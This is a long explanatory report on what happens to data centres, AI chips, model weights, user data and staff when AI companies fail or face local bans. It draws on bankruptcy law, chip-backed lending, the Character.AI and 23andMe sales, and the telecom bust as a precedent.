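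A shortage of electricity is more local, so companies can try to find ways around it. SpaceX's AI business ran gas turbines at its Colossus site in Memphis rather than wait for the grid to supply all its power. Others choose places with spare generating capacity. These workarounds move or delay a project, and they become harder as demand grows everywhere. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expects data centres to use 11.8% of American electricity in 2030 (range 9.5% to 15.3%), according to Tom's Guide's *AI data centers are on the ballot in 10 states tomorrow* (2026).

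That range is awkward for power companies, because if they prepare for 15.3% and demand turns out to be 9.5%, households may have to pay for the idle power stations and lines. Residential electricity prices have already risen by more than 10% nationally since 2024, and by more than 20% in Ohio, and voters have noticed. Data centres, fuel costs and ageing equipment have all contributed.

### Votes against data centres

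On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures about data centres, according to a CNBC count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents won 40 of them, all but the one in Harwood, North Dakota.

The data centre measures on the ballot in ten states were votes in individual communities, not the statewide bans that the headline of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) suggests, and they differed widely. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026) reports that Hubbard banned data centres outright, while Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned only those that use more than 25 megawatts. That limit allows an ordinary data centre but not the largest AI campuses, which need a gigawatt or more. One Kansas measure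 places a ten-year ban on sites that use over 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it. Elsewhere, some limits last 180 days, and the questions in Illinois were advisory.

Many approved projects can still go ahead because state law often protects them. National Law Review also expects existing data centres to become more valuable, since they will face less new competition and may be able to charge higher rents. The votes could therefore benefit some of the companies that voters oppose.

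A developer's obvious response is to build somewhere else. The United States has more than 35,000 towns, cities and townships, so 41 votes close off very little land. The votes do stop particular projects, and they add risk and delay to others, because a developer can spend years on a site and then lose a referendum. If opposition spreads, moving will get harder. In an August survey that The New Republic cites, 75% of Americans opposed data centres in their own communities, and in an October poll, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

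A state can block data centres across a much larger area than a town can. In April 2026, Maine's legislature voted to halt permits until November 2027 for data centres that need 20 megawatts or more. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026), but at least 21 Maine municipalities have passed similar restrictions. The bill by Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would stop construction across the country.

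Even a national moratorium can move construction abroad instead of preventing it. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and resumed in 2022 under tighter conditions. Developers turned to Johor, across the border in Malaysia, which became one of the fastest-growing data centre markets in Asia. The United States is much harder to replace than Singapore, because few countries could quickly supply as much electricity. But American companies could still build abroad unless an American ban also covered the computing power they own or rent in other countries.

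## What happens to chips and data centres when an AI company fails

Bans and power shortages mostly stop data centres before they open, but a company can also run out of money after its chips are running and customers depend on them. David Sacks has said that others would take a failed company's place. In this case, that would mean somebody buys or repossesses the equipment and keeps it running. Bankruptcy law makes this fairly likely for existing chips, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to order more.

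Neoclouds such as CoreWeave, which do little besides rent out AI chips, are the most exposed companies. CoreWeave made an operating profit of $207 million in the third quarter of 2026 but had net interest costs of $846 million, according to Globes' *הימורים על פשיטת רגל*. It owed $47.5 billion, nearly $11 billion of it due in 2027. It had still met all its lenders' financial conditions and had $5.7 billion of credit left to draw.

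### From a missed payment to an auction

If a neocloud misses an interest payment, its loan agreement usually allows a few days or weeks to catch up. After that, the lender can demand the whole loan at once. A secured lender, which has a legal claim on particular assets, can also seize and sell them. Most lenders would rather have payments than used chips, so they first try to negotiate. They might extend the loan or accept shares in exchange for part of it. Thomas points out in *CoreWeave Eyes $4.5B Loan, but Bankruptcy Odds Rise to 21%* that a default need not lead to bankruptcy.

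If the talks fail, an American company can file for reorganisation under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code. The filing immediately freezes most attempts to collect debts or seize property. Managers normally stay in charge under a judge's supervision. A secured lender can ask the judge to lift the freeze, or to make the company compensate it for the value its collateral loses while the freeze lasts. Lenders have good reason to ask when the collateral is chips, because chips lose value quickly.

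The company now needs cash for electricity and wages. It can often borrow from a new lender by offering to repay the new loan before older debts. When NFN8 Group, a bitcoin miner, filed for bankruptcy in February 2026, the court let it draw an initial $750,000 of a proposed $2.75 million loan, according to ElevenFlo. Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues warn in *AI Assets in Bankruptcy* that an AI company may struggle to get such a loan if it is unclear what it owns.

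A company in Chapter 11 can agree a plan with its creditors to reduce its debts and carry on. It can also sell its assets with the court's approval under Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code. The buyer gets the assets free of the old debts, and the creditors' claims move to the money the buyer paid. Usually one bidder sets a floor price, and others may then offer more. Character.AI, a chatbot company that filed for Chapter 11 in October 2026, had a $20 million opening bid from Disney for some of its assets, according to NDTV Profit's *How A $1 Billion 'Emotional AI' Startup Collapsed in Just Three Years*. It kept its service running but warned that it might shut down if no buyer wanted to continue it.

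The other main route is liquidation under Chapter 7. A trustee replaces the managers, normally closes the business and sells what is left. The chips can still be used after the business closes, either in another data centre or in the same one.

Money from the sale of pledged chips goes first to the lender they were pledged to. Money from other assets pays the costs of the bankruptcy, including the new loan, and then certain wages and taxes. Suppliers, ordinary bondholders and other unsecured creditors share whatever remains in proportion to what the company owes them. Shareholders come last and usually get nothing.

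### A ten-billion-dollar example

Suppose a company buys chips for $10 billion, using a $6 billion loan and $4 billion of its own money. The company then fails, and the chips sell for $4 billion. The lender takes all of that and is still $2 billion short.

If the company itself borrowed the money, the lender can usually claim the missing $2 billion alongside the unsecured creditors. If the company owes those creditors $8 billion and has $1 billion of other assets after costs, they and the lender each get ten cents on the dollar. The lender recovers another $200 million, which brings its total recovery to 70% of the loan.

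The buyer now has the chips for 40% of their original cost. To see how that affects prices, suppose the chips last another four years and cost $1 billion a year to run. Ignoring interest, the buyer has to earn $2 billion a year to break even, while a buyer paying the full $10 billion for identical chips would have to earn $3.5 billion a year.

| Decision | Cost of chips per year | Running cost per year | Income needed per year |
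|---|---|---|---|
| Buy new chips for $10 billion | $2.5 billion | $1 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Buy the failed company's chips for $4 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| Keep chips running after paying for them | – | $1 billion | $1 billion |

The auction buyer can therefore charge 43% less than a company that paid full price. Even if income fell below $2 billion, the buyer would lose less by running the chips than by switching them off, as long as income stayed above the $1 billion running cost. If income is between $1 billion and $3.5 billion, the old chips keep running but nobody orders new ones like them, so a crash could halt construction without shutting down what is already built.

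### Who owns the chips

Bankruptcy doesn't enlarge a company's property rights, as Chafetz and colleagues put it, so a bankrupt company can sell only what it owns. In the example, the company owned its chips, so the court's freeze covered them and the company could auction them.

Many AI chips belong to a separate company that exists only to own and finance them. In CoreWeave's loan of up to $8.5 billion in March 2026, an entity called CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VIII LLC owns the chips and is the borrower, according to Exame's *Como chips de IA viraram lastro para empréstimos e dívidas bilionárias* (2026). If CoreWeave went bankrupt, this entity would not have to go bankrupt too, and its lenders could in principle keep collecting the income from the chips or seize them.

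The anonymous Compute Law Blog notes that no court has yet decided whether such an entity would stay separate when an AI data centre company failed. The parent's other creditors would argue that the entity was never really independent. If they won, the blog says, the entity's lenders would become unsecured. That probably goes too far, because a lender with a valid claim on the chips would normally keep it, but the lender would have to wait for the parent's bankruptcy proceedings like the other creditors.

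Even a separate owner of the chips depends on the company that runs them. In *CoreWeave*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) examined the company's filed contracts and found that customers have to pay only if CoreWeave delivers. If CoreWeave's engineers left, customers could stop paying even if the chips still worked perfectly. The lenders would then need to find another operator quickly.

Other companies rent chips. In SpaceX's $43 billion deal, a trust buys Nvidia chips and leases them to SpaceX, which has to pay for five years even if the chips break or become obsolete. Tom's Hardware's *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal* compares this to aircraft leasing. A bankrupt company can usually keep leased equipment by catching up on its payments, or return it and leave the owner with a claim for lost rent. But a court may treat a lease as a disguised loan if the lease covers most of the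 equipment's useful life. Some of SpaceX's lenders worry that the company will launch the chips into orbit, where nobody could repossess them.

OpenAI and Anthropic often buy computing time instead of chips, so the failure of a frontier lab might put few chips up for auction. The first effect would be lost income for its suppliers. Nscale, a British neocloud, for example, relies on Microsoft and Anthropic for around 85% of its contracts, according to The Business Times' *Microsoft scraps UK data centre deal with Nscale, Telegraph says*.

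A failed AI company's contracts for computing time can be valuable. Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* ranks leases and contracts for computing near the top of the assets such a company may own. If a lab pays $1 billion a year for capacity that would now cost $1.3 billion, a buyer should be willing to pay to take over the contract, provided the contract and the court allow it. If the market price has fallen to $600 million, the lab will drop the contract, and the supplier will have to find another customer at the lower price.

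Yet another company often owns the building. Applied Digital, for example, raised $1.59 billion from bonds for a data centre that CoreWeave uses (Stan, 2026, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*). A lender that seized the chips there would still need a building with power and cooling to run them, so it would have a strong reason to make a deal with the landlord and leave them in place. Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, expects most of a failed neocloud's value to lie in its powered sites and grid connections, with the chips priced like ageing inventory.

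### What lenders think the chips are worth

Chip-backed lending has grown fast since August 2023, when CoreWeave announced a $2.3 billion loan led by Blackstone and Magnetar. The terms below come from Exame, Tom's Hardware, Global Data Center Hub's *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (2026), UDN's *需求強！CoreWeave籌43.5億美元、認購金額破百億 成功壓低借款成本* and Mint's *Nvidia wants AI chips to become fungible asset*.

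| Deal | Amount | What supports repayment | Length and price |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, March 2026 | up to $8.5 billion | Chips and a Meta contract | Gradual repayment by 2032 |
| CoreWeave, August 2026 | $2.6 billion | Chips and contracts averaging about three years | About five years |
| CoreWeave, December 2026 | $4.35 billion | Chips and a Meta contract | Six years, 3 points above a benchmark rate |
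| SpaceX, 2026 | $43 billion | Chips and SpaceX's lease payments | Five-year lease |
| Capacity for Anthropic, 2026 | $35 billion | Broadcom backstop for more than 80% | – |

Banks have begun making similar loans in Asia. Chuang and Liu's *Banks chase risky chip loans* reports one of $3.1 billion to Zankore, a data centre operator in Indonesia.

Investors expect these loans to be repaid even if the borrower gets into trouble. In late November 2026, the price of insuring CoreWeave's debt implied a more than 70% chance that the company would default within five years, according to The Business Times' *CoreWeave’s banks to sell US$4.5 billion Meta-tied loan next week*. That is about 21% a year, though such prices tend to overstate the chance because they include a reward for bearing risk. One of CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded 18%. Yet its chip-backed loans traded at around full value, and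 the December loan attracted more than $10 billion of orders.

This is decent evidence that lenders expect the chips to keep earning money after a default. It is weaker evidence of what the chips would sell for at auction, because the lenders are relying heavily on Meta's promise to pay. The same kind of hardware supports a bigger loan when a richer customer is using it. Cape Fear Advisors found that one CoreWeave loan advances 90% against one class of customer contract and 75% against another, and press reports identify the customers as Microsoft and OpenAI respectively.

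Contracts can also end before the debt is repaid. If CoreWeave repaid its August loan in equal instalments, about $1 billion of the $2.6 billion would still be outstanding when the average contract ran out. The gap is wider for buildings. Jeffrey Moerdler, a data centre lawyer quoted by Bisnow, says neoclouds sign 15-year leases while their own customers commit for three years at most.

After that, repayment depends on how long the chips stay useful. Nvidia argues that its best chips can earn revenue for up to ten years, while some lenders count on only three or four, according to Mint. If $10 billion of chips lost value evenly each year until they were worthless, after three years they would be worth $7 billion with a ten-year life, but only $2.5 billion with a four-year life. If the borrower had repaid none of a $6 billion loan, the chips would cover it in the first case and fall $3.5 billion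 short in the second.

Chips can keep working long after they stop being worth much. Andrew Chang of the rating agency S&P told Reuters that Nvidia's chips had so far worked well beyond five years, but that S&P still took a conservative view of their value. New generations arrive quickly, and there is little history of resale prices.

Rents give some indication of how fast chips lose value. An index from the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Feeley, shows that the spot price of renting an H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, fell by about 57% between late 2023 and October 2025, or roughly a third a year. A loan repaid evenly over five years would still have had 60% outstanding after two years, while the chips were earning 43% of their original rent. Lenders who relied on spot rents would have been in trouble. But part of the fall came from the end of the 2023 shortage, and capacity was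 scarce again by late 2026. *What happens if your neocloud fails?* (Kulp, 2026) quotes Greg Clark of the IT company GDT as saying it was "very difficult to find capacity these days".

Nvidia is trying to reassure lenders. In August 2026 it announced a $500 billion initiative with Blackstone, Apollo and KKR to finance its chips, and initially offered to guarantee no more than 25% of the chips' residual value in some deals. It has also agreed to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity until April 2032, according to The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave's Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?* These promises would help if one customer failed, but they would help less in a general slump, when many of them would fall due at once.

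### The failures so far

No large neocloud has gone bankrupt. Genesis Cloud, a Munich company that rented out chips, is in liquidation, but it had raised only $6.6 million and employed about 24 people, according to Bizety's *The Fall of Neocloud Provider Genesis Cloud*. Morgan Lewis (2026) noted in June that there had been virtually no bankruptcies to show how courts would treat AI assets.

Bitcoin miners are a reasonable substitute for AI companies here, since they also fill buildings with specialised computers that need a lot of electricity. When a miner fails, its machines can sit idle. Poolin stopped mining in Texas on 10 July 2026, two weeks before The Block's *Former bitcoin miner Poolin files Chapter 11, sets $52 million floor bid* (2026) reported its bankruptcy. It owed unsecured creditors about $163.7 million, so the opening bid of $52 million would pay them at most 32 cents on the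 dollar, before costs and other debts. NFN8 had leased machines from more than 250 parties and paid them out of mining revenue, according to Chapter11Cases' *Bitcoin Mining Company NFN8 Group Files Chapter 11*. Then a fire halved its capacity. The owners had a legal right to their machines, but their income from them depended on NFN8.

Core Scientific did much better. It filed for Chapter 11 in December 2022, kept mining bitcoin, and left bankruptcy in January 2024. It is now developing data centres in five states for CoreWeave, under a 12-year contract that could bring in about $10 billion. Its access to power became more valuable after it failed, because AI companies wanted power just as bitcoin miners had.

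### Why a failed company's chips may sell cheaply

In *Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity* (1992), the economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained why assets can sell for much less than their best users could earn from them. The best users of a specialised asset are usually other companies in the same industry. When the whole industry is doing badly, those companies are short of money too. The asset then goes to an outsider, who has to hire somebody to run it and worries about overpaying, or to the few insiders who still have cash.

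Suppose the chips in the earlier example are worth $7 billion to each of two rival cloud companies with customers waiting, and $4 billion to an investment fund that would have to find an operator. If both rivals have the money, they bid the price up towards $7 billion and the lender gets its $6 billion back. If neither can borrow, the fund buys the chips for $4 billion and the lender loses $2 billion. The chips are equally useful in both cases, so the loss comes from the rivals' lack of cash.

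A sale at low prices can also lead other lenders to lower their estimate of the value of the chips they hold as collateral, and to lend less against them. Companies that were relying on new loans may then fail, which puts more chips on the market. Shleifer and Vishny concluded that how much a company can safely borrow depends on how much its competitors have borrowed.

Aircraft provide some of the best evidence. Todd Pulvino's 1998 study of used airliners found that airlines short of money sold their planes at lower prices than healthier rivals did, and were more likely to sell to buyers outside the industry, especially in downturns. Airlines with money bought more planes when prices were low.

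Most neoclouds would be unable to buy one another. Industry executives expect only seven to ten out of hundreds to survive, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, IREN Bounce Overnight After Brutal Week*. Elon Musk said in October 2026 that lenders had almost stopped lending to data centre companies without substantial other revenue. SpaceX also rents out computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Neocloud stocks fall as Elon Musk warns*, so Musk has an interest in the outcome. But the yields on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds support a weaker version of his claim.

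The largest cloud companies have the savings to buy a failed company's assets at auction, but they may not want more chips. Amazon already has billions of dollars' worth of chips in warehouses because it lacks the power to run them, according to The Daily Upside's *Another Neocloud Meltdown Means Little to Big Tech’s Big Plans*. For Amazon, a failed company's electricity supply could be worth more than its machines. Prices would therefore fall far only if the largest cloud companies were also cutting back, or if competition and foreign-investment rules kept the best buyers out.

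### The telecom bust

Telephone and internet companies went through something similar after 2000. In the late 1990s they borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre, and many planned for internet traffic to double about every hundred days. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko calculated that it was doubling about once a year, which was still very fast but far too slow to fill the networks. By 2002, carriers were using only a small fraction of the long-distance fibre in the United States, and wholesale prices on the busiest routes had fallen by around 90%.

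Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002 owing about $12 billion, and WorldCom followed in July owing about $41 billion. Both companies' networks kept carrying traffic. WorldCom left bankruptcy as MCI, with much less debt, and Verizon later bought it.

Some assets sold for a small fraction of what they had cost. The Canadian company 360networks had spent close to $1 billion on a transatlantic cable, and in 2003 Columbia Ventures bought it for about $18 million, or roughly 2% of that. Columbia's owner had made his money in aluminium, so the sale is close to Shleifer and Vishny's case of an outsider buying when the industry has no cash.

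New construction collapsed, and American telecom companies roughly halved their capital spending between 2000 and 2003. Revenue at Corning, the largest maker of optical fibre, fell from $7.1 billion in 2000 to $3.1 billion in 2003. After 2003, nobody completed a cable on the main transatlantic route until Hibernia Express opened in 2015. The company behind it began with the cable that Columbia Ventures had bought cheaply.

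Traffic across the Atlantic grew enormously in those twelve years. Owners handled it by lighting unused fibres and fitting better equipment at the ends of existing cables. So the telecom bust stopped one kind of construction for more than a decade, even as use of the existing capacity grew. Other construction continued. Verizon began bringing fibre to American homes in 2004, because the glut was in long-distance networks and didn't make slow home connections any faster.

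### Whether a crash would stop new orders

An AI crash could follow the same pattern, but a halt in chip purchases would probably be shorter. Fibre lasts for decades, and better equipment can multiply the data it carries. Better software can improve an old chip's performance, but the chip itself can't be upgraded.

Suppose a crash leaves the industry with twice the computing power customers want, and demand then grows by 30% a year. If the equipment never wore out, demand would catch up in about 2.6 years. If a sixth of the original chips went out of use each year, it would catch up in about 1.5 years.

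Better chips would shorten the halt further. In the earlier example, nobody ordered new chips until they could earn $3.5 billion a year. If a new generation did the same work for half the purchase price and half the running cost, it would need to earn only $1.75 billion. Chip orders could therefore resume while prices were still too low for the auction buyer to break even on the old chips. Buildings and power lines last much longer than chips, so a glut of them could hold back construction well after companies had started buying chips again.

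The trouble among neoclouds in 2026 has not stopped the buildout so far, though it is only a partial test of what a failure would do. Firmus, an Australian data centre company, abandoned its share sale in October. Microsoft reportedly left an Nscale project in Essex, but this may have had little to do with money, because the site was not due to get power until the 2030s. SemiAnalysis expects data centres outside China to add 51 gigawatts of capacity in 2027, about twice as much as in 2026, according to The Daily Upside. Three quarters of the projects are already under construction, and most of the capacity will come from the largest cloud companies.

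A wave of neocloud failures might help the giants build, by freeing sites and electricity that they cannot get today. Only a glut like the telecom one would halt construction across the industry. Gartner, a research firm, expects data centre operators to need $8.5 trillion to cover their costs through 2030, but AI revenue to reach only $3.6 trillion. If that is roughly right, the giants would have to cut back too.

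Even then, training might not stop. At the prices in the example, a frontier lab with a fixed budget could rent 75% more computing power from the auction buyer than from a company that had paid full price for its chips. A crash would make it harder to raise money for much larger training runs, and without new chips the biggest possible run would eventually stop growing. Until then, any lab that still had money could train stronger models more cheaply.

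## What happens to models, data and staff when an AI company fails

Several buyers can run the same model from a failed AI company, whereas each of its chips can go to only one. The bankrupt chatbot company Character.AI held an auction in December. A new company called Smirks and Pangs won the app, the brand and the AI models, and Disney won a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the intellectual property, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Google had already licensed the technology in 2024, so three companies could end up with rights to at least some of Character.AI's work. A Delaware judge still has to approve both sales, at a hearing on 7 and 8 December.

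### What an AI company owns

An AI company's most valuable asset may be the weights of its models. Companies usually protect them as trade secrets, according to the law firm Baker Donelson's guide *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*. The law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Companies that are running out of money often cut security staff, which weakens their claim to the weights just before they have to sell them.

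Many smaller AI companies have adapted somebody else's model. A bankrupt company can normally transfer its contracts to a buyer, but it generally needs the licensor's consent to transfer a non-exclusive patent or copyright licence. If an adapted model is worth $50 million with the licence and nothing without it, the licensor can demand most of that for its consent.

Courts disagree about whether the bankrupt company can even keep such a licence for its own use. The federal appeals courts for California and Delaware don't allow it if the company would need consent to transfer the licence, even if it has no plans to transfer it. The appeals court for most of New England lets a company keep the licence if it carries on the business itself. Many AI companies are in California, and many large bankruptcies go through Delaware, so the stricter rule will often apply.

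Freely downloadable models come with conditions too. Meta's licences for its Llama models, for example, have required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. A start-up can build on such a model for free, but if Google bought the start-up, Google would need Meta's permission to keep using the model.

Chafetz and colleagues exclude companies that both develop and provide their own models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. These labs don't need anyone else's base model, but they have trained on other people's writing, pictures and code. Suppose a publisher licensed its archive to a lab under a contract with a clause that ends the licence if the lab becomes insolvent. Bankruptcy law overrides many such clauses, but not always in contracts that the lab has no right to transfer. If the licence ends, the lab and any buyer may have to stop using models trained on the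 archive. Spencer Fane notes that courts have yet to decide this.

A buyer also takes on some copyright risk. A court's sale order can free the buyer from claims about what the failed company did, but probably not from claims about the buyer's own later use of a model trained on unlicensed work. If a model would be worth $100 million without that risk, a buyer who saw a 20% chance of losing the model and paying $50 million in damages should offer no more than $70 million.

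Spencer Fane thinks a failed company's internal messages, code records and emails could be worth a lot as training data, although they may contain lawyers' advice and other companies' secrets. A frontier lab's records would also describe how it trained its models and which experiments had failed. That information could matter more than the weights, because it would help a buyer train the next model.

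### What customers keep

Customers who have their own copy of a model are much safer than those who use it over the internet. If a bankrupt company cancels a licence to its intellectual property, the customer can keep using what it licensed as long as it keeps paying royalties. A sale of the company generally doesn't end that right. Baker Donelson expects a licence to secret weights to qualify for this protection, but a contract for access to the company's servers may not. If the servers are shut down, a customer with only an access contract can claim damages as an unsecured creditor.

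Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner, could probably keep running OpenAI's models if OpenAI failed. An October 2025 agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032.

Humane's customers were left with very little when HP agreed to buy most of the company's assets in February 2025. Humane, which made a wearable device called the AI Pin, gave them ten days' notice that their pins would stop connecting to its servers. HP wanted the software, patents and staff but had no use for the product.

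### Why weights are not like chips

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A ten-gigabit-per-second connection can copy it in under 15 minutes. A company that sells its weights still has them unless it deletes every copy, and the buyer has no sure way to check that it did.

Weights can also lose value faster than chips. Apart from the time saved, a model is worth no more to a buyer than the cost of getting an equally good one another way. If a model cost $1 billion to train and the cost of matching it halves every year, it is worth at most $500 million after one year and $250 million after two. If another company publishes an equally good model, the price could fall to almost nothing in a day.

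A model's price can fall faster than the danger it poses. A model that can help someone plan a serious cyberattack can still do so after it becomes commercially worthless, though defences may have improved by then. A bankruptcy could therefore put a dangerous model within reach of people who could afford to run it but not to train it.

Nobody can recall a model's weights after a company has published them. If DeepSeek or Moonshot closed, it would stop training stronger models, but anyone who had downloaded its open models could keep running and adapting them.

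### The sale of private data

American bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal data. If a sale would violate the privacy policy in effect when the company filed for bankruptcy, the court can approve it only after a privacy ombudsman has been appointed and if nobody has shown that the sale would violate other laws. The ombudsman advises the judge but can't veto the sale.

The genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in March 2025 with data on about 15 million people. Regeneron, a drug company, won the first auction with a $256 million bid. State attorneys general objected to a sale without customers' consent, and about 1.9 million customers asked the company to delete their data. After a second round of bidding, a non-profit controlled by 23andMe co-founder Anne Wojcicki won with $305 million and promised to let customers keep deleting their data. According to Baker Donelson, the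 court held that state privacy laws still apply in a bankruptcy sale, and that the sale is governed by the formal privacy policy in force on the day of filing, not by everything the company has ever put on its website.

Character.AI's policy is harder to interpret. It let the company disclose users' information when selling its assets, but a notice on its website said it did not sell personal information for money, according to Crowell & Moring's *Ambiguous Privacy Policy Compels Judge to Appoint Privacy Ombudsman in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Chatbots on the platform had also apparently promised users that their conversations would stay private. If the judge follows the 23andMe ruling, those promises may not count as company policy, even though they may have led users to confide in the chatbots.

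The Character.AI chats in the planned auction come from more than 21 million American accounts and include conversations about suicide, eating disorders and sex. *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) reports that 42 attorneys general opposed the sale. The company now says it will exclude accounts of users under 18. That is a real concession, but the count of 2.1 million such accounts relies on the ages people gave when they registered, so the sale may still include some children's chats.

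The judge chose the company's narrower version of the ombudsman's job over the states' broader one (Sullivan, *Character.AI Gets Ch. 11 Ombudsman To Protect Data Privacy*, 2026). On 3 December the ombudsman joined the states in asking to delay the sale hearing by another seven days (Geoghegan, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*, 2026). Users outside the United States have even less influence. Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026) reports that 55% of downloads come from developing economies, and quotes a Kenyan official who insists that Kenyan law applies to foreign AI platforms. Kenya would find it hard to enforce that law against a sale in Delaware.

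### Who keeps a model safe during a bankruptcy

In a Chapter 11 bankruptcy, the company's managers remain responsible for security and preventing misuse. Federal law requires them to obey state law when running the business, and the freeze on debt collection doesn't stop governments from enforcing safety rules. In a Chapter 7 liquidation, the trustee, usually a lawyer or an accountant, could have to secure a frontier model after the security engineers have left.

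The judge mainly ensures that creditors get a fair process and the best offer, and does not test models. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the standard contract for buyers of the platform offered the assets "as is" and contained none of nine conditions the states had proposed. Under the terms the attorneys general challenged, the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honour requests to delete data. The company says in a press statement that Smirks and Pangs is committed to high safety and privacy standards, but this is a much weaker assurance than a contract.

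Athrappully (2026) reports in *We Do Not Sell Your Personal Information* that the attorneys general also argue the platform can't lawfully be sold without the safeguards that state chatbot laws require. If the judge agrees, the sale could give states a chance to impose safeguards. But few laws cover the risks frontier labs worry about most, and a buyer wouldn't automatically inherit voluntary promises such as those in the White House Accord.

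Another problem is that a trustee can normally abandon property that isn't worth keeping. In 1986, in a case about contaminated waste oil, the Supreme Court ruled that a trustee may not do so if it would violate a law that protects the public from identified hazards. A court could apply the same principle to dangerous weights, but only if a law already required their owner to secure them.

### How staff move to richer companies

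A bankrupt company can't sell its employees. California doesn't enforce most agreements that forbid people to join a competitor, so researchers there can leave for a rival as soon as their shares look worthless. Bankruptcy law also limits the bonuses a company can pay its executives to stay.

Rivals often make a licence-and-hire deal with a start-up instead of waiting for it to go bankrupt. In these deals, a large company pays for a non-exclusive licence to the start-up's technology and hires its leaders. The start-up keeps its other staff, customers and lawsuits.

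| Deal | Price | What the buyer got | What happened to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, 2024 | About $650 million | A licence, two founders and most of the staff | Inflection moved from its consumer chatbot to business customers |
| Google and Character.AI, 2024 | Reportedly $2.7 billion | A licence, both founders and some researchers | Bankruptcy in October 2026 |
| HP and Humane, 2025 | $116 million | Software, patents and most of the staff | The AI Pin stopped working |
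| Google and Windsurf, 2025 | About $2.4 billion | A licence, the chief executive and some engineers | Cognition, another AI company, bought the rest within days |

Character.AI's two buyers are offering $44.7 million in cash, with $24.7 million for the app and business and $20 million for Disney's licence, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. The total is less than 2% of what Google reportedly paid, and would cover about five months of the company's losses, which were $8 to $9 million a month. Lawsuits and ageing models had lowered the price, and the company had also lost many of its best people. Disney signed an agreement for transition services on 18 September, more than three weeks before the bankruptcy, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reported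 that Disney also hired the chief executive and several technical staff.

David Sacks's claim that others will take a failed company's place is probably most accurate for staff. A lab's researchers can move to a company with more chips and resume work on stronger models within weeks. If they go to several companies, they also spread what they know faster than an auction of the lab's assets could.

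### Who may buy

The highest bidder for a failed lab may be the rival that gains most from its disappearance. Suppose an independent investor could earn $4 billion from the lab's models, while the largest rival could earn the same $4 billion plus another $2 billion by charging customers more once the lab is gone. The rival would win the auction. American competition authorities can challenge such a sale, but they may allow it if the lab would otherwise close and has tried in good faith to find a buyer that would harm competition less.

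Bankrupt companies can seldom afford a long investigation. At Character.AI's rate of loss, a company would lose $48 million to $54 million in six months, more than both buyers are offering in cash. Licence-and-hire deals may also avoid the usual merger filing because nobody buys the company. But in 2024 Britain's competition authority decided that it could review Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger, then cleared it.

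**Foreign-investment review.** The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies, reviews foreign purchases that might threaten national security, and the president can block them. After the network company Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002, Hutchison Whampoa of Hong Kong and Singapore Technologies Telemedia agreed to pay $250 million for 61.5% of it. American officials worried about Hutchison's links to China, and the company withdrew in 2003. Singapore Technologies Telemedia took over Hutchison's share of the purchase and won approval after accepting security restrictions on the American network.

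In 2012 Wanxiang, a Chinese car-parts maker, won the auction for most of the battery company A123 Systems with a bid of about $257 million. The sale left out A123's military contracts, which an American company bought for $2.25 million, and CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investment, cleared the rest. A frontier AI lab could not easily separate its military and commercial work as A123 did, because a bank and an army might use the same model weights.

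Even the buyer can be hard to identify. Smirks and Pangs was formed one day before Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder. Its contract allowed foreign investors whose names only Character.AI would see. CNA has since identified the bidder's backer as a venture fund called Octave.

A foreign investor can also buy part of a healthy lab when one of the lab's shareholders goes bankrupt. Blockworks' *FTX can sell its Anthropic stake, judge rules* reported that in 2024 a judge let the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX sell its 8% stake in Anthropic. A fund owned by Abu Dhabi's government bought the largest part, while Anthropic reportedly refused Saudi money because of national security concerns.

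A court's approval of a sale doesn't replace an export licence, so a buyer would still need one to ship advanced chips to China. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration dropped them that May, days before companies had to comply. Those controls would not have covered published weights.

### Rich survivors, new owners or the state

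If only one frontier lab failed, its staff and customers would probably go to the largest surviving companies, which have the money and chips to use a frontier model. Some of them already have licences. In Gan's model, having fewer labs slows the race, but the model does not include the possibility that the survivors learn from the failed lab's research.

The models could spread more widely than the staff, because creditors may earn more from several licences than from one sale. Suppose one buyer would pay $10 billion for exclusive rights to a model. Four companies might each pay only $3 billion for non-exclusive rights, since they would be competing with one another, for a total of $12 billion. The creditors would prefer the four licences, and a judge looking for the best offer would have little reason to refuse.

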